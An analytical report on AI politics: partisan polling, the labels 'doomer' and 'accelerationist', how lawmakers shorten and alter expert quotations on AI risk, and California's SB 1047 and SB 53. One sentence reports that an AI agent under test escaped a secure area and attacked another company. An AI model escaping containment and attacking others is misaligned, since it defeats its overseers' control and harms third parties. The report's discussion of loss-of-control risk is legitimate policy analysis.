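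Trump gave a clear cue in September 2026 when he played down fears about AI and said the United States had to beat China, as Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reported on 14 September. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called on leading companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

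But that exchange came too late to have created the party gaps. Annenberg had found a 24-point gap between the parties on regulation by March, and Fox News had found in April that majorities of the two parties held opposite views of AI's image. YouGov's long-run comparison doesn't show when the change happened, because it breaks results down by ideology only for 2023 and September 2026.

An earlier cue, Trump's revocation of Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, fits the timing better. Five months later, Pew found the two parties equally worried, after years in which Republicans had been more worried. Trump may have reassured Republicans and alarmed Democrats, but people may also simply fear a powerful technology more when the other party runs the government. However, conservatives in YouGov's data did not become less worried between 2023 and 2026. Trump may have kept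 their worry from rising, but the data can't show that.

Republicans haven't followed Trump closely on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's job performance but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 42% were unsure. Asked about their own priority, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation, not far from the 80% and 10% among Democrats. Many Republicans may not have known Trump's position, because only 42% thought he put innovation first, and 28% thought he put safety first.

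Voters also hadn't settled on which party to trust with AI. In April, a Fox News poll found Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that independents sided with Democrats on AI. One would expect steadier results if the parties had long held opposite positions on the issue.

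Researchers could separate elite cues from the other causes by giving people the same argument for slowing AI and randomly attributing it to a Republican, a Democrat or no one. If Republicans supported slowing AI more when the argument was attributed to a Republican, the cue would have caused the difference.

### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

The technology industry also has camps, which don't match the political parties. "Doomer" is a loose name, used mostly by opponents, for people who think AI may well end in disaster. The anthropologist Spencer Kaplan, who studied the AI safety scene around San Francisco, says in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that he had never heard anyone in it call themselves a doomer. "Accelerationists", who want to develop AI as fast as possible, chose their own name, and many of them use "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism.

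Such labels can turn a view about evidence into a sign of group membership. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. New test results might lead the researcher to lower that to 10% or raise it to 40% without embarrassment. But if colleagues know the researcher as a doomer, lowering the estimate looks like deserting one side and raising it looks like loyalty. Listeners can also use the label to judge the researcher's next argument before hearing it. In the same article, the technology ethicist Brian Green calls "doomer" a "group signifier", because people who use it reveal their own camp when they place someone else in the opposing one.

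"Doomer" is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, according to Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers about their beliefs. Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that the word suggests a timid person who would have kept everyone on the farm during the Industrial Revolution, and that it discourages talented young people from careers that involve being careful. Technical safety research suffers less, in Sun's view, because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have taken up the cause. In Washington, Sun said, the word had become "an extremely effective insult". Sun has spent a long time among the people who use the word, but these are one reporter's observations and don't measure how many people changed jobs or votes.

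There is a case for using the labels. "Accelerationist" is accurate for someone who claims the name, and a short word is useful when the alternative is "person who assigns a high probability to catastrophe from AI". Naming the factions also helps outsiders see who wants what. People have sometimes adopted an insult and made it harmless, and the same could happen to "doomer".

The case against "doomer" is stronger, because the word is vague as well as hostile. Some people use it only for those who are nearly certain of catastrophe, and others for anyone who wants new rules. It also implies both a forecast and a policy position, though a person can expect disaster and think a pause would make it worse. "Accelerationist" has a milder version of this problem when writers apply it to someone who only opposes a particular law. Many researchers fit neither label, including those in Field's survey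 who took catastrophic risks seriously but also thought people overstate them. Writers can avoid these problems by describing the person's view, such as "she thinks the chance of extinction this century is above 10% and wants licences for large models".

None of the polls measured whether these labels have reached ordinary voters or changed their opinions. Public opposition to AI also doesn't divide into the industry's two camps. Sun describes a loose coalition that includes trade unions, social conservatives, environmentalists and defenders of states' rights. Their complaints range from lost jobs and chatbot companions to data centres and federal laws that would override state ones, and the label "doomer" doesn't fit most of these complaints.

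### Other explanations for the split

No poll trend shows that wording caused liberals and conservatives to diverge. YouGov asked both groups the same question, so its phrasing can't easily explain why only liberals became more worried. Liberals and conservatives may have encountered different words in the news, but the polls don't record what they read. The government's switch to "Super Intelligence" came too late to explain the gaps pollsters had found by spring 2026.

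Views of the president are one rival explanation. In the poll where most voters in both parties put safety first, only 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's AI policy. Liberals could become more worried under Trump just because they doubt the government would step in if something went wrong, without copying Democratic politicians. If this is the main cause, worry should fall among liberals and rise among conservatives after a Democrat wins the White House. But cues from politicians could produce the same reversal, so the timing alone wouldn't show which explanation is right.

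Distrust of technology companies may also have contributed to the political gap. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust that common can explain the gap only if it is stronger or has grown faster on one side. Liberals may have less experience of AI's benefits. YouGov (2026) found in March that 71% of very liberal Americans had tried AI and only 18% used it regularly, compared with 61% and 28% of very conservative Americans.

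People who use AI regularly tend to have a better opinion of it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Using AI may not be what improves their opinion, since people who dislike AI are also less likely to use it. The pattern also doesn't necessarily extend to fear of extinction. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

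Attitudes to regulation in general probably explain part of the party gap on AI policy. In Annenberg's summer survey, Democrats and Republicans differed by only 5 points on whether AI would be bad for the country but by 22 on whether government had regulated it too little. Someone who thinks federal agencies usually make things worse may fear AI and still not want them to control it. Even so, 58% of Republicans wanted more regulation, as did a larger majority of Democrats, and only 9% of Republicans thought there was too much. These attitudes also can't explain the trend in YouGov's polling on extinction, which measured concern rather than views on policy.

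### Evidence from outside the United States

Worry about AI has been growing in Britain too. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, after a week of public warnings about it. Trump's approval ratings and American party loyalties are unlikely to be the main reason for Britons' worry, so at least some of the rise in concern probably has causes shared across countries, such as the warnings or what people have seen AI do.

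But a national rise doesn't show whether Labour and Conservative voters are moving apart. Comparing party trends across countries could help distinguish between the explanations. If the left became more worried than the right under both left-wing and right-wing governments, general attitudes to business and regulation would look more important than dislike of a particular leader. If the gap appeared only where party leaders disagreed about AI, the better explanation would be that voters were following their leaders.

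## Which expert claims do politicians quote, and what changes on the way?

Politicians who give the public cues about AI usually get their facts from someone else. The sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished three ways officials use research. They can use it to settle a choice, such as which of two vaccines to buy. They can use it to understand a problem differently, even if it doesn't tell them what to do. And they can quote it to justify something they already wanted.

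It is hard to tell from a speech whether an expert changed a politician's mind or is being quoted to support a view she already held, because she may quote the same expert in either case. Dates can help. If she held the position before the expert spoke, the expert's words can't have produced it.

Politicians' use of the CAIS statement is easy to track because its wording is public and fixed, and they can read all of it aloud in ten seconds.

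### An extinction warning in Brussels

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement on AI risk in full to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, less than four months after it was published. In the official text, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, she credits the statement to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts", then sets out three plans.

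The first was to adopt the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, as soon as possible. She had promised a law on AI in 2019, so the statement helped to justify this plan but can't have inspired it. She also wanted an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one that summarises climate science for governments, and she announced that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's supercomputers. The panel follows naturally from a call to make AI risk a global priority. The supercomputer access doesn't, though the statement doesn't rule it out because it names no policy.

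In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, treats the speech as a victory for AI companies. Kayser-Bril argues that the companies, faced with laws on discrimination and deepfakes, talked about future catastrophe to make those problems look small. Lists of AI risks from the US government in 2016 and the Commission in 2021 did not include the collapse of society. If the statement put that idea into the Commission's speeches, it changed how officials thought, which is Weiss's second use.

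The rest of the argument fits the speech less well. Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen praised American companies' voluntary rules "a few seconds" after quoting the statement. She actually said more than 300 words in between, including a call for Parliament to finish a binding law that covers discrimination. Kayser-Bril also writes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the statement. They signed it, along with hundreds of academics, but a non-profit wrote and published it. Critics can also change a claim when they repeat it, and this change makes the statement look more like a company product than it was.

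### What campaigners gave lawmakers

In Britain, a campaign group called ControlAI took the statement to lawmakers in person. García Martínez describes these meetings, held between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Just over a third of the lawmakers were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks, and few had staff with time to research it.

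García Martínez advises campaigners to read out the CAIS statement and hand over the list of signatories, rather than open with "AI poses an extinction risk". A lawmaker who hears that opening will ask how AI could do that, and a policy adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Lawmakers scan the list for names they know, and some remark that even Bill Gates is there. If they suspect company heads of exaggerating the risk to attract investment, García Martínez points to Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who risked losing valuable shares by speaking out.

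The statement was one of several quotations that campaigners offered politicians. For loss of control, García Martínez recommends the 2025 edition of the international safety report and a speech by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". So campaigners were quoting a minister to other politicians. García Martínez also suggests memorable lines, such as "AI is grown, not built", and a remark by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. García Martínez explains that lawmakers won't want to speak in public about an argument they can't repeat in their own words.

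One in three of the lawmakers, or about two dozen, later supported the campaign publicly, acknowledging the concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. This result is notable because people had told ControlAI that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. But it comes from the campaign's own account, which García Martínez wrote as a guide for other campaigners. Lawmakers who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the email. The campaign also had no comparison group that heard the same case without the famous names, so its success rate can't show that the names persuaded the lawmakers.

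### Two debates in Westminster

The statement came up in the House of Commons on 10 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025) and in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Both transcripts are from a website that republishes the official record. The table compares von der Leyen's speech with how four speakers used the statement.

| Speaker | How much of the statement | Who the speaker said was behind it | What the speaker wanted |
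|---|---|---|---|
| von der Leyen, September 2023 | All 22 words | "Hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" | The AI Act, an international panel, supercomputers for start-ups |
| Iqbal Mohamed, independent MP, December 2025 | All 22 words | "hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders" | A British AI law |
| Lord Fairfax, Conservative, January 2026 | The first 12 words | "Nobel Prize winners, leading AI scientists and CEOs of AI companies" | A ban on developing superintelligence in Britain and an international agreement to prohibit it |
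| Lord Goldsmith, Conservative, January 2026 | All 22 words | "Hundreds of AI experts" | A prohibition on superintelligence until people know how to control it |
| Baroness Ritchie, Labour, January 2026 | A paraphrase | "the CEOs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind" | Regulation and ways to hold companies accountable |

Fairfax quoted the statement only as far as "global priority", leaving out "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". He then said that, in his opinion, AI should be "*the* global priority", which ranks it above the risks the signers had placed beside it. He made clear that this was his own view, but anyone who knew only his version of the statement couldn't tell that he was going further than the signers.

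Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech. García Martínez's post also gives the shortened statement and credits it to "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies", then quotes it in full a few lines later. Fairfax describes the signers in almost the same words, so the wording probably came from the campaign. It also makes the signers sound slightly more distinguished than they were at the time, because Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, won their Nobel prizes in 2024, the year after they signed.

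Shortening the statement may have made it easier to accept, since many Americans who disagreed with it in 2023 objected to the comparison with nuclear war, but there is no sign that Fairfax cut it for that reason. He had a few minutes to speak, and Goldsmith read the full sentence later in the same debate.

Ritchie's paraphrase changed the meaning more than Fairfax's cut did. She said that AI companies "appear to agree with the scale of the risk" and gave their heads' signatures as an example, but the statement doesn't say how large the risk is. Mohamed quoted the whole statement but told MPs that the signers were warning them to make sure AI "does not get out of control". Many signers do fear that, but the statement doesn't mention control.

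Politicians changed other expert appeals too. Goldsmith described the open letter of March 2023 as a call for companies to hold off building more advanced AI "until we know more about it". Its signatories had asked for a pause of at least six months, a period that had long passed when he spoke. In the Commons debate, the Welsh MP Ben Lake described the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The original has two conditions for lifting the ban, a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. In Lake's version, scientists had to agree that the work could proceed safely and with some "human and democratic control", and public support was no longer a separate condition.

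Several peers had brought the same material to the Lords debate. Baroness Cass said she could "discard some of my quotes" because earlier speakers had used them. Baroness Foster said that developers grow modern AI instead of building it like a machine, and Goldsmith quoted Amodei's 3%. Both points are in García Martínez's post, but neither peer mentioned ControlAI, and both points were already circulating widely.

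Peers received briefings from others besides campaigners. The House of Lords Library, which provides impartial research, published an introduction to the debate that mentions privacy, bias and misinformation among the first risks. The Institution of Engineering and Technology sent a briefing urging a broad view of AI safety, including financial harm and mental health. Baroness Browning and Lord Clement-Jones both drew on that briefing. Baroness Kidron used the debate to warn about Britain's dependence on American technology companies, and Baroness Bennett doubted that language models would ever lead to AGI.

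Most MPs in the Commons debate talked about present harms, even though Mohamed had introduced it as a debate about AI killing people or escaping control. They raised chatbots that give advice on suicide, scams that copy a relative's voice, biased training data and the use of novelists' work without payment.

In his speech, Fairfax clearly used experts to justify a view he already held. He told peers that he had first raised the subject in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*, and ControlAI later gave him new quotations. The statement is more likely to have changed the thinking of lawmakers who knew little about AI before their briefings.

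### The missing half of Hinton's remark

Mohamed also quoted Hinton as saying "I actually think the risk is more than 50% of the existential threat". Hinton said this in June 2024, but immediately added "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He then gave a figure of 10 to 20%, which he thought plausible after considering the opinions of everyone he knew.

Hinton gave both figures. The higher one is his estimate from his own reading of the evidence, and the lower one is his estimate after allowing for the chance that other experts see something he has missed. Mohamed could fairly say that he was reporting Hinton's own view, but he quoted Hinton as an authority, and Hinton had explained why he preferred to give the public the lower figure.

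Campaigners' websites had already shortened the remark to different degrees. ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*, a long list of quotations, includes Hinton's reason for not using the higher figure but omits the lower figure. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, omits both the reason and the lower figure, though it does say that Hinton was giving a personal estimate.

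Hinton has since given other figures. TechSpot quotes him putting the chance that AI will "take over" at 10 to 20%, which he called "just a wild guess". PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* reports that he also said "kinda 50-50" about whether the outcome would be good for humanity. These numbers describe different events (a takeover, an existential threat and a bad outcome), so they don't show that he keeps changing his mind. PauseAI warns readers that the figures on its list are hard to compare. Mohamed thanked PauseAI's staff for helping him prepare, but he didn't give MPs any such warning.

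The page on the book's website also points out that one person may give a high figure because they think humanity can't prevent disaster, and another because they think it can but won't. Only the second person is giving governments a reason to act, and a legislature can't tell from the number alone which of them it is hearing from.

Fairfax told the Lords that Amodei had put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at between 10% and 25%. As quoted by ControlAI, Amodei said in October 2023 that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization might be somewhere between" those figures. Fairfax presented this tentative guess as an assessment, and changed the risk from a catastrophe that most people could survive to an existential one.

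Fairfax also shortened a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. His written question for the debate gave the warning as "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems". When he spoke, he said "risks from non-human … AI systems", which makes a possible future danger sound as if it already exists. Peers could still read the longer version in the written question.

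Baroness Ritchie said she understood from ControlAI's briefings that "no technical solution is in sight" for controlling superintelligence. She added that OpenAI seemed to agree, and quoted the company as saying that controlling such systems "requires more technical work". That phrase could describe a problem that will take a year to solve or one that nobody knows how to approach.

Even an exact quotation can mean something different to a new audience. As Axios points out, researchers may say 10% to express how little anyone knows about an unprecedented technology, but almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane or a drug. A peer who hears "10% to 25%" may hear a more definite warning than Amodei gave. That warning isn't necessarily too strong, because someone who can't rule out a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe has good reason to be alarmed.

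### How ministers replied

Neither minister mentioned extinction in reply. In the Commons debate, Kanishka Narayan said that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", and described the government's spending on AI and its tests of more than 30 advanced models. Lake had asked Britain to bring the major powers together to agree a prohibition on superintelligence. Narayan answered that Britain was working with allies to raise security standards.

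In the Lords, Fairfax had asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens human extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to champion an international ban. Lord Leong, replying for the government, agreed to none of this. He said there was "considerable debate" about when AGI and superintelligence would arrive, and that some experts believed AGI could come by 2030. He promised up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable. After Fairfax had added urgency to McCallum's warning, Leong made it sound more routine by saying it was not about "panic or science fiction scenarios" but about responsibility.

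Peers kept asking the government about superintelligence. On 26 January, it answered that people were still debating how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Three days later, Lord Hunt, who also thanked ControlAI for its support, asked about an international moratorium. Baroness Lloyd began her reply with AI's potential for science, public services and growth (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Hersey reports that the government thought Britain could best protect itself from future harms by becoming a world leader in developing and deploying AI (*UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026).

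Ministers also quoted experts, but without naming them, and their wording changed. In early January, Leong cited experts who thought AGI could arrive by 2030. On 3 February, in a reply published by Parallel Parliament (2026), the government cited experts who thought AI "could exceed human capabilities" by that year. The second forecast is arguably bolder, because AGI need only match people. The government was by then citing a date similar to the one Fairfax had used, but without drawing his conclusion from it.

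These exchanges contain no evidence that the CAIS statement determined any decision. Westminster Brief shows that in June 2026, a peer opening a debate on a possible AI law was still complaining that the government's approach was largely "wait-and-see".

Support for the campaign grew all the same. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that more than 125 British lawmakers were backing it by the end of July. Ahmed says the campaign wants superintelligence formally recognized as a threat to national and global security, a milder phrase than "extinction risk". Baroness Berger, who leads the effort in Parliament, still argued that companies were racing ahead "despite acknowledging that it could pose an existential threat". She also wanted serious investment in British AI, which has little to do with the CAIS statement.

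Meanwhile, a new prime minister had given an AI minister a place at cabinet meetings. The briefings may have contributed to that decision and to the growing list of supporters, but lawmakers had other reasons to pay attention. Shortly before Ahmed's article appeared, OpenAI revealed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

### Hopeful claims in the US Senate

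Optimistic claims can lose their qualifications as well. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In 15 hours of testimony, Leach found three ideas that witnesses and senators shared.

The first claim is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Sam Altman told senators that OpenAI was working on tools that might "one day" help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems couldn't do so. At a later hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, gave curing cancer as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses", though Altman had described it only as a hope. Leach also objects to Stuart Russell's estimate that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, because Russell didn't tell the hearing how he had reached it.

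The second shared idea is that nobody can stop AI. Blumenthal brought up some experts' call for a pause at a hearing with testimony from Yoshua Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the letter asking for one. He didn't dispute their reasons, but said a pause wasn't going to happen because companies were in a gold rush.

Leach calls the third idea AI nationalism. It is the belief that American companies are building technology that carries American values, and that strict regulation would be un-American or would help China. The head of one AI company warned senators against copying China's "state-driven approach". IBM's witness asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. British ministers took much the same position two years later, though they didn't necessarily get it from IBM.

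Leach argues that the technology industry supplied these ideas and senators adopted them. The witness list only partly supports this. Leach writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent" the industry and says at one point that ten of sixteen did, but the list has 21 names.

| Leach's description of the witness | Number |
|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 |
| Academia or ethics research, with present or past industry ties | 4 |
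| Formerly in the technology industry | 1 |
| Academia, without industry ties | 4 |
| News media and their trade associations | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

Thirteen of the 21 had some tie to the industry, but they include William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, and the ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google. Both appeared at a hearing for insiders, and neither represented a company.

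The order of the hearings also makes it harder to show that senators took these ideas from executives' testimony. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", followed by Senator Cory Booker using "the same metaphor", but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Senator Chris Coons also worried about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, before the company head's warning at the fifth. Senators may have picked up these ideas from the industry outside the hearings, or both groups may have drawn on older American beliefs about technology, some of which Leach traces to enthusiasm for the internet in the 1990s.

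Warnings about catastrophe aren't among the three ideas, although Amodei, Bengio and Russell all testified. That may be because Leach was looking for ideas based on faith in progress or on the industry's view of the public interest. Leach doesn't count how often each idea came up, so the study can't show that the three dominated the hearings. Leach also argues that these ideas pushed present harms aside, but two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes. The finding about Altman's claim is the clearest because readers can compare the two quotations.

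### What makes a claim quotable

The following is inference from a few speeches and hearings, chosen because they contain expert claims. Nobody has counted the claims that politicians ignored.

Politicians in these cases preferred short claims from famous people, especially when the speaker seemed to be arguing against their own interest, as when the head of an AI company says that AI could be disastrous. In the two British debates, nobody cited the large 2023 survey of AI researchers or the international safety report, although García Martínez recommends the report to campaigners. The survey's median of 5% and mean of 16% need more explanation than a Nobel laureate's "more than 50%". Kayser-Bril, who thinks the attention to extinction is a mistake, similarly suggests that politicians and journalists probably found extinction "more relatable than statistical biases".

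Politicians also seem more likely to quote a claim that recommends no policy, because they can use it to support different ones. Von der Leyen used the CAIS statement to argue for giving start-ups more computing power, and Fairfax used it to argue for banning superintelligence.

The words politicians dropped mostly made a claim less certain or put it further in the future, such as "might be", "potential future" and "one day". Politicians dropped them from promises as well as warnings, so alarmism can't be the whole explanation. Short speaking times probably account for some of the cuts. Speakers also have a motive to leave out whatever weakens their case, and readers can't tell from an edited quotation which reason applied.

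Politicians seem more likely to keep a condition when the claim makes no sense without it. Lake and Goldsmith both called for a prohibition on superintelligence and kept an "until" condition, though they worded it differently. Hinton put his lower figure in a separate sentence, where it was easy to omit.

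## What do policymakers do when experts contradict one another?

Ursula von der Leyen and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had to make decisions about AI while experts contradicted one another. Von der Leyen repeated a forecast that came largely from the heads of technology companies, and scientists asked her to retract it. Newsom vetoed a bill that had split some of the best-known AI researchers, commissioned a report, and signed a narrower bill a year later.

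### Human reasoning by 2026

On 20 May 2025, von der Leyen told a conference on the European Union's budget that the negotiators of the existing one had expected AI to approach human reasoning only in about 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. Officials had committed 90% of the budget in advance, and she was arguing for more freedom to respond to surprises, from floods to new technology (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

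The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission what evidence it had for the forecast. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts: Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

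On 10 November, the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the claim. It had 73 signers at first, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 within days. A passage reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, calls the executives' predictions "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The signers argued that repeating such predictions without independent checks damaged the Commission's credibility and fed a financial bubble. They also thought it would make officials worse at judging claims by the companies they regulate. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* adds that they saw no empirical data supporting a forecast that AI would soon reason at a human level.

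The letter's passage on the Commission's sources names the three executives but not Bengio. The charge of marketing doesn't fit him, because he is an academic who has spent years warning about AI. But three of the Commission's four experts ran companies that profit from high expectations of AI.

Von der Leyen's claim also became stronger as others repeated it. She had said that AI would "approach" human reasoning, but MLex summarized her as claiming that AI would reach it. The headline of Combs (2025), *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, uses the word "superintelligence", which doesn't appear in her speech.

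A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ, in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year. It was only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, so planning had to stay flexible, according to the spokesperson. This is a fair defence of the budget argument, which needed only the premise that forecasts can change a lot in five years. But "we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction, and the spokesperson didn't explain why the Commission had trusted the people who made it.

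"Approach human reasoning" is too vague to test precisely, but von der Leyen's forecast looks good at the end of 2026. In mathematics it was, if anything, too cautious. In July 2025, two months after her speech, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In 2026, AI solved open research problems in mathematics. Its reasoning is less reliable on some problems that people find easy. The signers were right that AI wouldn't match people at everything by 2026, but von der Leyen hadn't predicted that it would.

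The forecast's accuracy doesn't show that the Commission chose its sources well. The executives had probably seen unreleased models, so their predictions were informative, but outsiders couldn't easily separate the information from salesmanship. The Commission could have compared the predictions with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That is a much higher bar than approaching human reasoning, and the date may prove too late. Giving both forecasts and explaining the difference would still have told the audience more than giving one.

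The Commission may also have looked for some of its sources only after the speech. L'Indipendente reports that the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman because the Commission's reply contained a URL associated with ChatGPT. If staff used a chatbot to find supporting quotations for the reply, the speech may not have been based on them.

In September 2026, von der Leyen relied on executives again, this time for a warning. She told the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow work on "self-recursive models", apparently meaning AI that improves itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). If the developers were of that view, she said, "then we should be too". She promised to bring the major laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help. She also promised to work more closely on safety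 with Canada, Britain and other countries (Euronews, 2026, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*).

The executives did not all agree. The day before the speech, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had argued that competition already gave laboratories a reason to build AI safely. A warning is harder to dismiss as marketing than a boast is, but a coordinated slowdown could also protect the companies already in the lead. Amodei's proposal included an exemption from American antitrust law. His concern may be sincere, but officials would still need independent advice on whether his proposal serves the public.

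### California's two bills

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), three prominent AI researchers and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that companies wouldn't need a licence or a government agency's permission to train a model. According to the forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*, the bill's sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers and 120 employees of leading AI companies among its supporters.

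Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists among the bill's critics Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Li argued in Fortune that the bill would hold back university researchers and developers who share their models openly. Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, expressing "enormous respect" for her research but calling the bill a "light touch" first step.

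Opponents of California's SB 1047 cited research as well as famous names. A letter to the speaker of the state's Assembly, posted on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats, cites a paper on emergent abilities, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. The letter cites it as support for the claim that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked an idea about such models. The paper usefully showed that many sudden jumps came from the way researchers scored their tests, but a skill that grows gradually can still become dangerous. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, from a group of business groups and think tanks, links to another letter on the same website.

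Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

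Newsom took two positions on evidence that are hard to combine. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, meaning a study of where its abilities are heading. He did not say how much evidence would be enough. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Deepfakes and privacy breaches easily meet that standard because they already have victims, but no analysis can provide that kind of evidence for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

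Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied in a statement on the California State Senate's website that Newsom had accused the bill of going both too far and not far enough. Both criticisms can be true, because a law can burden harmless uses of large models and miss small models that are dangerous. Wiener also called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked empirical evidence, since leading AI experts had helped write it. But experts can support a bill for reasons beyond the evidence, and experts who opposed this one were just as sure of their case.

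Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Newsom announced leading researchers would help California with a "science-based trajectory analysis". Courthouse News named them as Li, Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Tour Chayes and former California Supreme Court justice Tino Cuéllar. Li had publicly opposed the bill, and none of the four professors who had written in its favour was among the three, so supporters could reasonably have feared a report that recommended doing nothing.

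In their June 2025 report, Li, Cuéllar, Chayes and their colleagues recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that whistleblowers have legal protection, and that developers report serious incidents. They wrote that they were uncertain whether the people who predict extreme risks are right, but that if those people are right, inaction now will have extremely serious consequences.

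Newsom called the report a "roadmap" in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), which he issued exactly a year after the veto. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes SB 53 as a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
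| Safety plans | Developers write, follow and publish them | Developers write, follow and publish them |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year | No such requirement |
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Serious incidents | Developers report them to the state | Developers report them to the state |
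| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

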